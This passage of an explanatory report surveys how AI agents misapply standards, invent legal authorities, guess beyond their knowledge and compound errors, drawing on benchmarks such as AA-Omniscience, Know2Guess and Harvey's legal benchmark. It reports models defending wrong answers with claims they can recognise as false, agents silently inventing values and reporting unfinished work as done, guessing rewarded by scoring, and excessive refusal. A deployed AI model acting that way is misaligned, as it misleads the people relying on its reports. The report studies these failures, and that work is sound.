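A mean of 60 is therefore an average grade, not the percentage of answers that were right. It could come from answers that all left out something critical, or from a mixture of perfect and hopeless ones. Qiu and colleagues report that most answers had major issues, which covers the last four categories, but they don't give a count for each, so we can't tell how often the models invented a clause and how often they forgot one. There is also no category for using the wrong edition of a standard or misreading a table.

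The test may have caused some of the omissions, since the prompt asked for a concise answer and capped its length at 512 tokens. Qiu and colleagues dropped 32 of the 100 questions because the experts disagreed so strongly about them, and agreement on the rest was only moderate. Some raters marked more harshly because they knew an AI had written the text. Qiu and colleagues add that even Hong Kong's Buildings Department may interpret the same provision in different ways.

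The experts rated every model higher for clarity than for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 79.4 for clarity and 65.9 for accuracy.

To test recall more directly, Ezzakri and colleagues wrote 500 multiple-choice questions about tables in the specifications of 3GPP, the partnership that sets standards for mobile networks. Eight people with experience of those standards checked the questions. A typical easy question asks for the spacing between radio subcarriers in reference channel G-FR2-A3-11, which is 60 kHz. Each model received the table's number and the document's title but not the table. It answered each question 16 times, and the researchers scored its most frequent answer.

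No general model answered more than 40.6% of the questions correctly. Guessing would score 20% if every question had five options, as the published examples do. The low scores matter if an agent answers from memory when it could have opened the document. The scores alone are not a serious failing, since few engineers could recite these tables either.

Newer closed models do not seem to have solved this. *TelecomGPT-R1* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists TeleTables scores of 48% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37% for GPT-5. It does not state whether these models were given the tables, but such low scores suggest that they were not. It also lists GPT-OSS-120B at 30%, against 40.6% in the original study, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

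### Applying a standard that the model can see

Ezzakri and colleagues then asked the same questions with the right table in the prompt. The difference between the two conditions shows how much of the failure was a failure of recall:

| Model | From memory | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.6% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 49.4% |
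| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on telecom documents | 58.0% | 65.0% |

The two strongest models in the table avoid most of their errors when they are given the numbers. Qwen2.5-7B still gets half the questions wrong, so it has trouble reading tables as well as remembering them. Training it on telecom documents more than doubled its score from memory, but with the numbers supplied, the trained version still scored far below a model that reasons better and had no such training.

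Ezzakri and colleagues leave open whether the models never learned the tables or learned them in a form they could not use. The stronger models can interpret such tables when given them, but this doesn't show what they had already learned.

The table is harder to read when an answer depends on several conditions. On single attempts, Qwen3-32B answered 94.7% of direct look-ups correctly but only 62.5% of questions that combined several conditions. It made no mistakes on small tables and got 88% right on large ones. The corridor question is the harder kind because the agent has to combine the number of people, the exception and the edition.

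The table's format also affects accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that accepts images, scored 85.6% when given the table as marked-up text but 77.2% when given a picture of it. A company that keeps its standards as scanned pages may get less accurate answers for this reason alone.

These scores probably overstate how well agents would do in real use. The test supplied the right table, whereas an agent has to find it among many specifications. Before the test, Ezzakri and colleagues also had a language model answer each basic question four times with the table in view, and they discarded any it got wrong more than once. This removed faulty questions, and probably some sound but hard ones too.

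AI agents can also misapply standards in clinical coding, the job of translating a patient's notes into codes from an official list. One such list, ICD-10-CM, has 72,000 billable codes, according to *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025). Only the most specific codes are valid for billing, so E11 (type 2 diabetes) can't be used in place of E11.9 (type 2 diabetes without complications). In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote the correct description of a condition next to the wrong code.

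*Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) tested 33 models on choosing primary care codes from a list of search results. Because the models were given the candidate codes, the test mainly measures how well they apply them. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model picks wrong codes or misses right ones. The best score was above 0.8 for 28 models, but above 0.85 for only 10. Most models almost never invented a code, so supplying the list dealt with one of the five errors, the invented clause. However, the models still sometimes chose a real code that did not fit.

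An agent may also have to write a document that meets a standard's many small requirements at once. Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026), in *From Regulation to Implementation*, had five models write two kinds of document required by European law. One was part of a battery passport, a digital record of what a battery contains. The other was a data protection impact assessment, in which an organisation analyses the risks of handling personal data. Each model wrote each document 20 times under each of four prompts, for a total of 800 documents.

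Most of the prompts supplied legal text, a summary of it or detailed rules, so the study mostly measures how well models apply rules they are given. The sparsest prompts left the model to decide which fields or sections the document needed, which depended partly on recall.

The battery passports contained nearly all the required information, but few fully followed the technical format required for other companies' software to read them. Of the 400 passports, 329 were valid JSON, a common format for structured data, and 253 (63.2%) matched the published schema. Only 13 (3.2%) passed the complete validator, which also checks things like the relationships between elements.

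More detailed instructions made the passports less likely to match the schema. The share that matched fell from 98% when the prompt contained the text of the Battery Regulation to 5% when it contained annotated legal text and the full official template. The template probably led the models to write longer and more deeply nested files, which gave them more chances to make errors. Bücheler and colleagues also cut off outputs at 32,000 tokens, which could have broken some long files. This would explain at most 71 of the 387 failures, because a file that is cut off partway is not valid JSON, and only 71 of the failed files were invalid JSON.

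Data protection impact assessments have no fixed format, but the models left out required content when writing them. On average, they included the mechanisms for ensuring compliance less than half the time, and they often omitted the risk that remains after safeguards or the limits on how long data may be stored. One prompt quoted the part of Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation that lists what an assessment must contain. The storage limits come from a different article, so a model that works only from the quoted passage will miss them, just as an agent misses requirements when it ignores a cross-reference.

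For most models, a prompt that listed 21 required items made the assessments more complete and more consistent between runs. GPT-4o's consistency score rose from 0.49 with the legal text to 0.77 with the list. The models' training data very probably covered storage limits, since the regulation is among the most discussed laws on the web. The list may have helped mainly by prompting the models to use information they had already learned.

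The completeness scores measure only whether an item is present, so a badly reasoned risk analysis can still count. Three of the five models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and GPT-4o was already old in 2026. Today's strongest models might make fewer of these mistakes.

### Authorities that do not exist

Lawyers cite earlier decisions much as engineers cite standards, and the best-documented case of AI inventing such a source comes from the courts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

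Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of such cases. It held 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details. With a few exceptions, he includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, not if an opponent merely alleged it (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*).

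The figure counts only the times a court noticed a false citation and wrote about it. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. The count is therefore a poor measure of how often law firms' own systems invent authorities. It also doesn't measure recall or application, since in most cases nobody knows what material the AI tool was working from.

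New cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by late November. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and told Robert there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Lawyers' use of AI seems to have grown over the same period. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If that holds more widely, false citations have become rarer per use of AI. However, some of the apparent decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more of the recent decisions.

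An invented case is the easiest kind of false authority to catch. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, distinguishes five faults in legal citations. A search of a case database can expose a case that does not exist, or a reference that leads to a different case from the one named. A checker needs the text of the opinion to catch a wrong page number, an inaccurate quotation or a real case that does not support the argument. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated authorities, which a database search would have exposed, and seven misrepresented ones, which someone would have had to read the opinions to find.

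## Answering beyond what the model knows

An agent answers beyond its knowledge when it presents a guess as a fact. In the repair case, the agent promised the tenant that the work would comply with BS 7671 without checking which edition was in force.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) defines three boundaries, each inside the last. The universal boundary contains everything people know and can express as questions and answers. The parametric boundary contains the facts a particular model stores, meaning those it gets right for at least one way of asking. The outward boundary contains the facts the model gets right on every question a tester has tried about them.

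Let $Q_k$ be all the questions that ask for fact $k$, and $\hat{Q}_k$ the few that a tester uses. $P_\theta(a \mid q)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the right answer $a$ to question $q$, and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold that the tester chooses. Then:

$$\text{parametric: } P_\theta(a \mid q) > \varepsilon \text{ for some } q \in Q_k$$

$$\text{outward: } P_\theta(a \mid q) > \varepsilon \text{ for every } q \in \hat{Q}_k$$

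In the repair case, the question was which ordinary sockets need a residual current device. The 2008 rules require one for sockets up to 20 amps, and the 2018 rules for sockets up to 32 amps. Suppose a model answers "32 amps" only 30% of the time when the question just mentions BS 7671, because it learned from many old forum posts, but 80% when the question names the eighteenth edition. With a threshold of 50%, the fact is inside the parametric boundary. It is outside the outward boundary if the tester used both wordings, but inside it if the tester used only the second. Li and colleagues call such knowledge "prompt-sensitive".

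Information in the prompt also affects which questions a model can answer correctly. A model that has never seen the 2018 clause can answer correctly if someone pastes it into the prompt. If someone pastes in the 2008 clause instead, a model that would have answered "32 amps" may switch to "20 amps". The survey cites several studies in which false statements in a prompt led models to abandon correct answers.

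If a model is credited with storing a fact whenever it answers one wording of a question correctly, it can pass with a lucky guess. Calderon and colleagues used a stricter test that required correct answers to four questions about each fact.

### Ignorance that the model can and cannot detect

These definitions cover whether a model can answer a question, but not whether it can detect when it can't. Li and colleagues call all the facts a model lacks "known unknowns", and they leave "unknown unknowns" undefined because there is so little research on them. But a missing fact is a known unknown only if the model has some internal signal that the fact is missing.

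A model that lacks the 2018 limit, and has no sign that anything is missing, will answer "20 amps" with full confidence. Another model might, if asked, give itself a 40% chance of being right, but still answer "20 amps" without comment. The tenant would see the same message from both. Asking the models how confident they are would reveal doubt only in the second, because the first has none.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that two early models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, often made claims they could recognise as false. On three sets of questions written for the study, the models tended to give a wrong answer and then defend it with a false claim. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models seem to have committed to an answer and then produced text to support it.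 However, identifying a mistake afterwards doesn't prove that a model had any sign of it when it answered.

### A test that penalises wrong answers

Most tests of knowledge count only right answers, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a test that distinguishes the two. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 drafted the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous and easy ones. One question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 decision of the Arkansas Supreme Court.

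The models have no search, tools or documents. Their instructions tell them to make clear when they don't know an answer or need more context, because this is better than getting it wrong. A second model then sorts the answers into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and not attempted ($a$). If the right answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Three measures follow:

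$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c + p + i + a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out every question the model got right. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% and an accuracy of 57% on the original questions, according to the website Live in the Future. It therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all questions.

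Any two of a model's accuracy, net score and hallucination rate are enough to calculate the third. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The difference is the share of questions it got wrong, 22%. It failed to answer 32% correctly, so its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If $A$ is its accuracy, then $A - 0.11(1 - A) = 0.54$, so it was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%.

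| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | original | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | original | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
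| GPT-5 (high) | original | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |

Several of these entries are calculated from rounded figures, so they may be slightly off. Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate could be from 65% to 73%.

Claude Fable 5.1 knows more than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it answers most of the questions it can't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon usually abstains on such questions, although both models received the same instruction.

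At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis later listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33. Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 probably understates the improvement.

The best model at launch depended on the field. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. Artificial Analysis now shows scores by field as colours, with a separate scale for each field that runs from its worst model to its best. The colours can help a law firm choose a model, but they don't show whether models know less about law than about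 medicine.

The scores don't predict how often an agent will be wrong in ordinary work, because the company chose questions that were hard for strong models. The test is also a weak check for outdated knowledge, because at launch fewer than 2% of the questions concerned facts that first became available in 2025.

An agent with a search tool could look up many answers, but it still needs some stored knowledge to search well. The launch announcement for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't know the abbreviation may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

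### Rare facts and the pressure to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace guessing to two stages of a model's development. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They argue that this would produce false statements even if every sentence in the text were true.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" presents a proof that uses a language model to classify statements as true or false. A statement is classified as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this method misclassifies many statements, the model must also generate many false ones, at roughly twice the classification error rate or more. Correct spelling can be learned because it follows patterns, but no pattern reveals a birthday the model hasn't seen, so a model that imitates statements about birthdays will make some up.

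To estimate how often this happens, they use an idea from Alan Turing. Suppose that 20% of the examples in a large sample are facts that turn up only once. The next fact that someone draws from the same source then has about a 20% chance of being new. The model may have memorised every one-off in its training text, but the number of one-offs indicates how many facts it never saw. For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate has a floor:

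$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, and $N$ is the number of examples. Each question has at least $m$ possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, $\delta$, measures a kind of miscalibration that is usually small after pretraining. The formula holds with a probability of at least 99%. If $s$ is 20%, $N$ is a billion and $\delta$ is negligible, the floor for birthdays is about 19%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 90%, so the formula guarantees nothing. A small specialism may have many unseen facts, but this proof gives no estimate of how many.

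The argument fits isolated facts such as the county in *Loveless v. Diehl*, which may appear in very few places. It fits the socket rule less well, because electricians discuss it on many websites. It also doesn't easily explain why models have often made up references, since authors and publishers mention published works repeatedly and few should appear only once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that models may represent this kind of information poorly, whereas a database of titles would be reliable.

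The minimum error rate applies only to a model that has only been pretrained. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer what it can from a database and a calculator and reply "I don't know" to every other question. Further training can also teach a language model to abstain.

### When an answer is worth giving

The second half of the argument is that guessing survives that further training because of how models are tested. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores, and most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Under that rule, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

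A penalty changes the calculation. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right should answer if its expected score is above zero:

$$p - L(1 - p) > 0 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad p > \frac{L}{1 + L}$$

If a benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 point, as in AA-Omniscience, answering helps only if the model is more than 50% confident. That threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 points and 90% with a penalty of 9.

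The penalty for wrong answers also affects which model looks best. Claude Fable 5.1 is right about 9 percentage points more often than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also wrong about 17 percentage points more often, so it would score higher only if the penalty were less than about half a point. A penalty that small might suit someone brainstorming search terms, but it would be a poor basis for choosing a safety device.

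Kalai and colleagues' 2026 study tested the effect of scoring on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. It included a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if it finds that the answers disagree. When the questions didn't mention scoring, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28 under scoring that deducts one point for each wrong answer. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave the safeguard out.

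Adding the scoring rule to each question, even without the safeguard, raised GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models had apparently been giving some answers that they could have withheld. In AA-Omniscience, models are told only that abstaining is better than being wrong, not how much better.

With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. They were too confident even though they had been told the penalty for a mistake. This part of the problem looks more like a failure to detect missing knowledge than a response to bad incentives.

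The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage caution, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in current models came from developers pursuing those scores.

### Familiar names

A model may miss a gap in its knowledge because it recognises the subject of a question without knowing the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, and found patterns that respond to whether the model knows facts about a particular athlete or film. By strengthening these patterns, they could make a chat model refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. They had found the patterns in the model before its chat training, which suggests that chat training used an ability the model already had.

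Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declines to answer a factual question. When it recognises a name such as Michael Jordan, internal features suppress the refusal. Anthropic's researchers think that some hallucinations are "misfires" of this mechanism. For example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model doesn't know the requested fact about him.

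If the names of standards work like people's names, this would be a serious weakness in specialist work. "BS 7671" is a familiar name, but the wording of a particular clause in a particular edition may not be familiar. The name would then stop the model from refusing a question that it should refuse. Wu and Xiao's finding that models made more errors on redefined everyday words than on made-up ones would fit this explanation, although they did not look inside the models.

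Both studies concern recognisable names, and neither shows that the same mechanism governs questions about clauses or technical terms. They also used models that are now old. According to *Seven Mental*, a set of notes on the research, Anthropic's tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts.

### Questions with no answer

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, tested whether models abstain when a question has no answer and still answer when it has one. Their 1,200 questions include 960 based on public question sets about common sense, trivia, medicine, science and problems that combine several facts. A program generated the other 240, for which no unique answer should exist:

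- 96 ask about invented people, works, records or events.
- 84 ask about an unsupported connection between plausible things, such as the pathogen linked to a cluster in "the Silver Registry and the Stoneford ward log".
- 60 leave out information that the answer requires. In one, a case note lists two possible diagnoses but no final assessment, and the model has to name the final diagnosis.

Reviewers checked each of the 240 and searched public sources for answers. Nine openly available models then took a test of 867 answerable and 213 unanswerable questions, without tools. The instructions offered "I don't know" as an option and kept it separate from refusing on safety grounds. Reliability is the share of all questions on which a model either gave the right answer or correctly abstained. The table covers five of the models:

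| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.3% | 46.0% | 5.7% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 44.2% | 52.2% | 3.6% | 93.9% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.3% | 29.8% | 36.0% | 100% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.7% | 39.4% | 32.9% | 80.8% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.4% | 58.4% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 35.5% |

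Qwen3.5-9B had the highest reliability and abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions. But it gave wrong answers to 399 answerable questions and abstained on only 49, which would be a hallucination rate of 89% under AA-Omniscience's formula. It could usually tell when a question had no answer, but it rarely recognized when it didn't know the answer to an answerable question. An agent in a specialist field more often needs to recognize what it doesn't know, since somebody usually knows the answer.

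Even when language models succeed on unanswerable questions, they may be relying partly on the questions' style. Meng and colleagues trained a simple program to tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones using only words and short runs of letters. Given a random question of each kind, it identified the unanswerable one 98% of the time, helped by words such as "observatory" and "festival".

Small changes in the instructions also had a large effect on how often the model abstained. With a shorter prompt, Llama-3-8B abstained on 73% of unanswerable questions, up from 11%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 41% to 37%.

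Meng and colleagues tested only open models with up to 24 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest systems.

### Refusing too much

A model can reach a hallucination rate of zero by refusing every question. It would then have a net score of zero on AA-Omniscience, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 at launch but would put it far behind the leaders now. No model came close to refusing every question, and even the most cautious attempted 42% of them.

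Ranking models by hallucination rate alone still favors those that are too cautious. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in version 1.1, at 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three. The third-highest net score is 46, so Gemini 4 Argon must be right on fewer than half of the questions. A buyer should look at how often a model is right as well as how often it hallucinates.

In Know2Guess, Qwen3-8B abstained on every unanswerable question and on 36% of the answerable ones. Meng and colleagues call the second group of abstentions unnecessary because those questions have answers, but abstaining was the right decision if the model didn't know the answer.

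Qwen2.5-3B would probably have answered wrongly on most of the answerable questions where it abstained. Its accuracy on answerable questions was 27.7% when it could abstain and 32.2% when a different prompt made it answer everything. It therefore gave about 39 fewer right answers when it could abstain, although it abstained on 285 answerable questions. Abstaining on 285 questions at random would have lost about 92 right answers. The comparison is rough because a prompt's wording affects accuracy in other ways too. Llama-3-8B scored six points lower with the prompt that required an answer, although it had hardly ever abstained when it could.

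Abstaining may also have been the right response to some of the supposedly answerable questions. One published medical example asks which of "the following" would *not* appear in the liver of a person with chronic alcoholism, but the only option given is described as a common wrong answer. The expected reply is "chronic hepatitis", though a careful doctor would ask to see the list. If many of the medical questions have this fault, that would help explain why Qwen3.5-9B's reliability was 25% in medicine, compared with 72% in common sense.

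Scoring an abstention as zero treats it as free, but someone then has to find the answer another way. If abstaining costs $K$ points, a model should answer when $p - L(1 - p) > -K$, which means:

$$p > \frac{L - K}{1 + L}$$

With a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, the model needs to be 90% confident to answer if abstaining carries no penalty, and 80% confident if abstaining loses 1 point. When the penalty for abstaining is as large as the penalty for being wrong, the model should always answer. In the repair case, the agent should have been very sure of its answer before it decided not to ask the surveyor, because asking would have taken a phone call and a mistake about the socket could leave someone without protection from an electric shock.

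## Reasoning and acting without the domain's knowledge

An agent that lacks a piece of specialist knowledge often makes plans and calls tools anyway, using what it does know. People sometimes call the result "reasoning collapse", a phrase that covers several different problems.

An agent may start from a false premise and reach a wrong outcome even though each later step is valid. It may make up a value it needs without saying so. It may also lose its plan and repeat the same searches, try tools that can't help, or stop halfway. Only the last of these looks like failure to someone watching, because the first two can end with a tidy report that the job is done.

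### A ten-ton air conditioner

In another invented case, a property manager in Texas asks an agent to arrange the replacement of "the 10-ton unit on the roof". In air conditioning, a ton is a unit of cooling power, about 3.5 kilowatts, which dates from the time when people cooled buildings with ice. A 10-ton rooftop unit weighs roughly half a ton. The agent takes "10-ton" to be the weight, and the mistake spreads:

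1. The agent notes that the unit weighs 20,000 pounds.
2. It finds in the building's file that this part of the roof can hold 6,000 pounds, and concludes that the roof needs strengthening.
3. It plans to hire a structural engineer and a heavy crane, and to close the street.
4. It calls the crane company's booking tool and enters a load of 20,000 pounds.
5. The tool returns "confirmed", and the agent tells the manager that everything is arranged.

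The booking tool checks only that the form is complete, so its confirmation doesn't show that the weight is right. But the agent had a clue in step 2. The old unit had stood on that roof for years, so it can't have weighed more than three times what the roof can hold. An agent could notice this without knowing anything about air conditioning, and then look up the term or ask.

A slightly different request could produce the other two problems. If the manager had written only "the unit on the roof", the booking tool would still have required a weight. An agent could have silently filled the gap by entering a plausible 1,500 pounds, much as GPT-5.2 restored the missing words in the definition of standby redundancy. An agent could also lose its plan by repeatedly searching for a way to put 20,000 pounds on a roof that can't hold it.

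Lin and colleagues sort agents' errors by the stage at which they enter. The examples in the last column are invented:

| Stage | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The agent misunderstands the goal, divides it badly or makes a flawed plan | It reads "10-ton" as a weight |
| Execution | It picks an unsuitable tool, or omits or invents a value that the tool needs | It makes up a weight for the booking form |
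| Perception | It misreads what comes in | It misreads a photo of the unit's label |
| Memory | It stores or retrieves something false or out of date | It saves the wrong weight and uses it again next year |
| Communication | It passes false information to another agent | It tells a budgeting agent to pay for a stronger roof |

The survey lists 18 causes of these errors. One is planning overconfidently beyond what the agent knows, and another is reasoning poorly about things it does know. A third is failing to notice that a plan can't work with the tools and information available, which can lead an agent to invent values. The survey doesn't estimate how common each cause is. Its definition of hallucination is broad enough to include errors caused by a faulty camera, so a hallucination under that definition need not involve missing knowledge.

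### How errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. An agent that is right 95% of the time per step would complete ten steps without error about 60% of the time:

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a twenty-step task only 36% of the time. To complete a ten-step task 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99% of the time.

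However, the steps in a real task are seldom independent. The formula that always holds uses the chance of getting each step right *given that* all the earlier ones were right:

$$P(\text{all right}) = P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times \dots \times P(n \mid 1, \dots, n-1)$$

Suppose an agent does 100 jobs of ten steps each. In five jobs it misreads a term at the start and gets all ten steps wrong, and it does the other 95 perfectly. It gets 95% of the steps right and fails five jobs. If the same 50 errors were scattered at random across all the steps, about 40 jobs would fail.

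The choice of remedy depends on whether the failures share a cause. One glossary entry might fix all five jobs that failed because of a single misread term, but it would do little for 40 jobs that failed because of unrelated slips.

Agents can also recover from errors. If an agent catches and repairs half its errors before they do damage, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and it completes ten steps 78% of the time. But later steps may be harder than early ones, because the agent has to keep track of more material.

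The simple formula can be far from real results, as an older test of legal agents shows. In *LegalAgentBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave eight models 300 tasks about Chinese law, courts and companies, and 37 tools for searching and calculating. Most of the tasks require a chain of look-ups, or "hops". For example, to list the courts in the same district as the Beijing First Intermediate People's Court, an agent must first find the district, then search for its courts.

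The table shows the scores of two models that alternated between reasoning and using tools. The "predicted" column gives the score GPT-4o would get if it were as accurate on each hop as it is on one-hop tasks.

| Hops | Tasks | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, predicted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 92.6% | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| 2 | 80 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 69.8% |
| 3 | 60 | 75.0% | 79.5% | 47.5% |
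| 4 | 40 | 64.2% | 73.6% | 47.9% |
| 5 | 20 | 61.2% | 68.2% | 45.7% |

GPT-4o's score falls somewhat faster than predicted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score drops steeply up to three hops and then hardly changes, which can't happen if every hop carries the same independent risk. The comparison is rough because the scores measure the share of expected keywords in an answer rather than the share of tasks completed, and only 20 tasks have five hops.

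### Legal agents, then and now

Li and colleagues attribute some of the failures on LegalAgentBench to a lack of legal knowledge. Models confused the date a case was filed with the date of the trial, and they misread the parts of case numbers. The agents could search 26,951 entries from legal books, but the researchers found that they often didn't recognise the need to. Even when a search returned the right law, models sometimes misjudged its scope. So some of these errors came from failing to notice a gap in their knowledge or from misapplying knowledge, although the researchers didn't count how many.

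The models in that study are now old. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, has launched a more recent test called the Legal Agent Benchmark. An agent receives a folder of documents and must produce a finished piece of legal work. LawNext's *Some thoughts on Harvey's launch of LAB* (2026) describes a sample task about a fictional $458 million company purchase. The agent must find the clauses in eight contracts that apply if the company's ownership changes, assess the risks and write a memo. The memo must meet all 57 criteria to get any credit.

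*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that the best model passed 7.1% of the tasks in May 2026. Agents that checked a draft and then revised it scored 1.5 percentage points higher on average, while those that never reviewed their drafts scored 1.2 points lower. These differences are large next to a top score of 7.1%, but better agents may simply be more likely to revise.

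Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a stricter rule. Work gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning an error that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Three AI judges grade each of 120 private tasks, and the score is the average share of judges who find that the work meets every criterion. These are five of the current results, all at the models' highest effort setting:

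| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Muse Spark 1.3 meets more of the criteria than any other model in the table, but it also hallucinates the most, so a lawyer who chose a model on the criteria alone would pick the one whose work most needs checking.

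Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results on Harvey's private tasks without the hallucination rule. Muse Wonder Full scores 23.3% and GPT-6.2 Astra 16.3%, but GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher in the test that applies the rule. The two tests also use different judges and software, so the rule may not be the only reason the order changes.

The scores are low partly because an agent has to meet many criteria at once. If every task had 57 criteria and failures were independent, a model that met 94.4% of the criteria would meet all of them on only about 4% of tasks. Astra for Law does much better than that, so either most tasks have fewer criteria or its failures cluster in particular tasks.

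GPT-6.2 Astra rarely hallucinates but scores low, so most of its lost credit must come from omissions and faulty analysis. The results don't show how many of those failures come from gaps in legal knowledge rather than careless reading. The hallucination check compares the work with the documents in the folder, so it may miss false statements about law that the documents don't cover.

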